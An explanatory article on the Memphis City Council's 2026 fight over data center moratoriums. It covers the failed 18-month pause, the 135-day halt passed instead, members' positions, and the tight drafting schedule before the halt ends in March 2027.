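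Hundreds of people had come to City Hall that night. The disorder followed the postponement, according to TMZ's *Elon Musk Data Center Fight Sparks Chaos at Memphis City Council Meeting* (2026). The council then abruptly stopped its business when the crowd erupted, according to Daily Memphian's *City Council business paused after data center discord*. Gainor's CNN report, *After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos* (2026), described protests, calls to police and a fist fight.

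The earlier votes help explain the crowd's anger. The pause had passed both times the council voted on it, so supporters had good reason to expect a third vote, but that vote had now been postponed twice. The postponements also gave developers five more weeks, from mid-September to October 20, to file applications under the old rules.

### How one year became 18 months

News organizations disagree about the length of the pause that failed on October 20. The dates of their reports suggest that it changed late:

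- **October 12:** County commissioners advanced a pause of up to a year for the unincorporated area, a step that mirrored the council's direction, according to The Daily Memphian.
- **October 20, before the vote:** Gainor described the city's plan as a pause of up to a year.
- **October 20, after the vote:** Gainor and Reiss, also writing for CNN, called the defeated measure an 18-month pause. CBS News called it a one-year moratorium.
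- **October 22:** West Kentucky Star gave 18 months.
- **November 2:** BDCnetwork's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026) gave one year.

Eighteen months is probably the correct length of the pause. CNN changed its figure after the meeting, which a news organization would normally do only if it had learned something new. West Kentucky Star's report, from the news service The Center Square, also gives eighteen months. The sponsors or their allies most likely lengthened the pause on October 20 or shortly before, and CBS News and BDCnetwork may have kept the one-year figure from earlier coverage. The measure may also have combined one year with a six-month extension, which would make both figures partly correct.

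Nobody seems to have explained the change publicly. Supporters may have wanted more time because the county has to approve the permanent rules too. In August, the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy had called for an 18-month moratorium across Tennessee, but nothing connects its request to the Memphis measure.

The longer pause was harder to pass because members who liked the frameworks for taking less than a year had less reason to vote for an 18-month pause. The measure failed by one vote, so the added six months could have changed the outcome.

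### The two votes of October 20

The long pause needed a majority and failed on a tied vote. Johnson (2026) reported in *Community Members React to Failed Data Center Moratorium Vote* that the council then passed the 135-day pause instead. The council has 13 seats but cast only 12 votes on each measure, so each time a member was absent or abstained, or a seat was vacant.

Six members had supported the long pause and six had opposed it. The short halt got seven votes, so if the same 12 people voted on both measures, at least one member from each group voted for the halt.

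The totals fit two simple explanations. All six opponents of the long pause may have backed the halt as a milder alternative, joined by one supporter, while the other five supporters held out for more. In that case, the halt was mainly a way to avoid a longer one. Or all six supporters may have accepted the halt as better than nothing, joined by one opponent, while the other five opponents rejected any pause. That would mean seven members wanted to slow data centers down, and strict rules would have a good chance of passing.

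### Where the members stood

All six members who voted no on the long pause had voted yes at its first reading in August, assuming the council's membership had not changed since then. Daily Memphian's *How the City Council voted on data centers* covers both October measures. Members' earlier statements are only a rough guide to the October votes, but they show that many who voted yes in August had different aims.

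| Member | Role and stated view |
|---|---|
| Jana Swearengen-Washington, chair | Sponsor. In August she said the pause was not a ban and would give the city time for a full review. |
| JB Smiley Jr. | Sponsor. In August he objected that the council had not known about Minihard and that the city had no rules on distance or noise. |
| Jerri Green | Sponsor, according to the later August list. |
| Yolanda Cooper-Sutton | Sponsor, according to the first August list. On September 1 she said the frameworks ignored the placing of data centers in Black communities. |
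| Janika White | On August 18 she asked whether a pause could lead to lawsuits. |
| Philip Spinosa | On September 1 he proposed setting terms without closing the door to data centers. |
| Jeff Warren | On September 1 he proposed disclosure, penalties and limits on cooling, but did not want to drive data centers away. |
| Rhonda Logan | On October 20 she said land use was the only thing the council could control. |

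The remaining five members also voted for the pause in August. The sponsors probably cast several of the six votes for the long pause. Spinosa and Warren may have opposed it, since both had proposed ways to keep allowing new data centers, although a member could want both a pause and a framework.

Logan's remark is harder to interpret, because a member who wanted to change the zoning could have supported either pause to allow time for that.

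### What the 135-day halt covers

The halt stops data center approvals and gives the council time to review issues including zoning, according to West Kentucky Star. If Cardozo's headline is right that the halt covers only new applications, the city can keep processing permits that companies requested by October 20. If it covers all approvals, those companies have to wait and may have grounds to sue.

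As with the longer proposals, nothing suggests that the halt affects data centers already running. It lasts until March 5, 2027, which fits a count of 135 days from the day after the October 20 vote. Counting from the day of the vote gives March 4. If the satellite estimate of February 25 is right, Minihard will be finished about a week before the pause it prompted ends.

It is unclear how the council passed the halt in one night, because an ordinance needs three readings. Members may have substituted the shorter term into a measure that had already had two readings, or the halt may have had its own earlier readings. The March end date suggests that the October 20 vote was final. West Kentucky Star calls the measure an ordinance. If the council had instead used a resolution, which needs only one vote, a developer could have argued that state law requires an ordinance for a moratorium.

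The pause's odd length of 135 days may come from Mayor Paul Young's 90-day study of rules for large data centers. The study would leave the council 45 days to act, a little more than three readings take.

### Drafting by early December

By mid-November, the council had put aside what The Daily Memphian called "a raft of similar and competing proposals." Council members and city planners were working on a more specific set of ideas for data center regulations and land-use requirements. Some of these ideas were in writing.

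This was progress, and probably better than having each member promote a separate outline, because the planners know the development code and would have to apply whatever the council passed. But it is unclear how much of Spinosa's, Warren's or Cooper-Sutton's work went into the draft. Neither the council nor the County Commission appears to have adopted permanent rules by December 5, about a third of the way through the 135 days.

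The remaining time is tighter than it looks. If the council keeps to its usual Tuesdays, its last meeting before the halt ends is March 2, 2027. Working backward from a third reading that day gives this schedule:

1. **January:** the Land Use Control Board holds its hearing on the draft.
2. **February 2:** first reading.
3. **February 16:** second reading.
4. **March 2:** third reading.

If Young's study began around the October 20 vote, it would end around January 18, about two weeks before the first reading. The planners would have to give the board a draft before the study ended, or hold the hearing in the last days of January. The County Commission would also need to approve the changes during the same weeks. One postponement like those of September and October would push the final vote past the end of the halt.

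The council could extend the halt, but it might not have the votes. The original passed with seven, the fewest that make a majority of 13. If the halt ends before the new rules are law, companies can again apply to build data centers by right. Members who want weak rules, or none, therefore only have to delay the draft until March.
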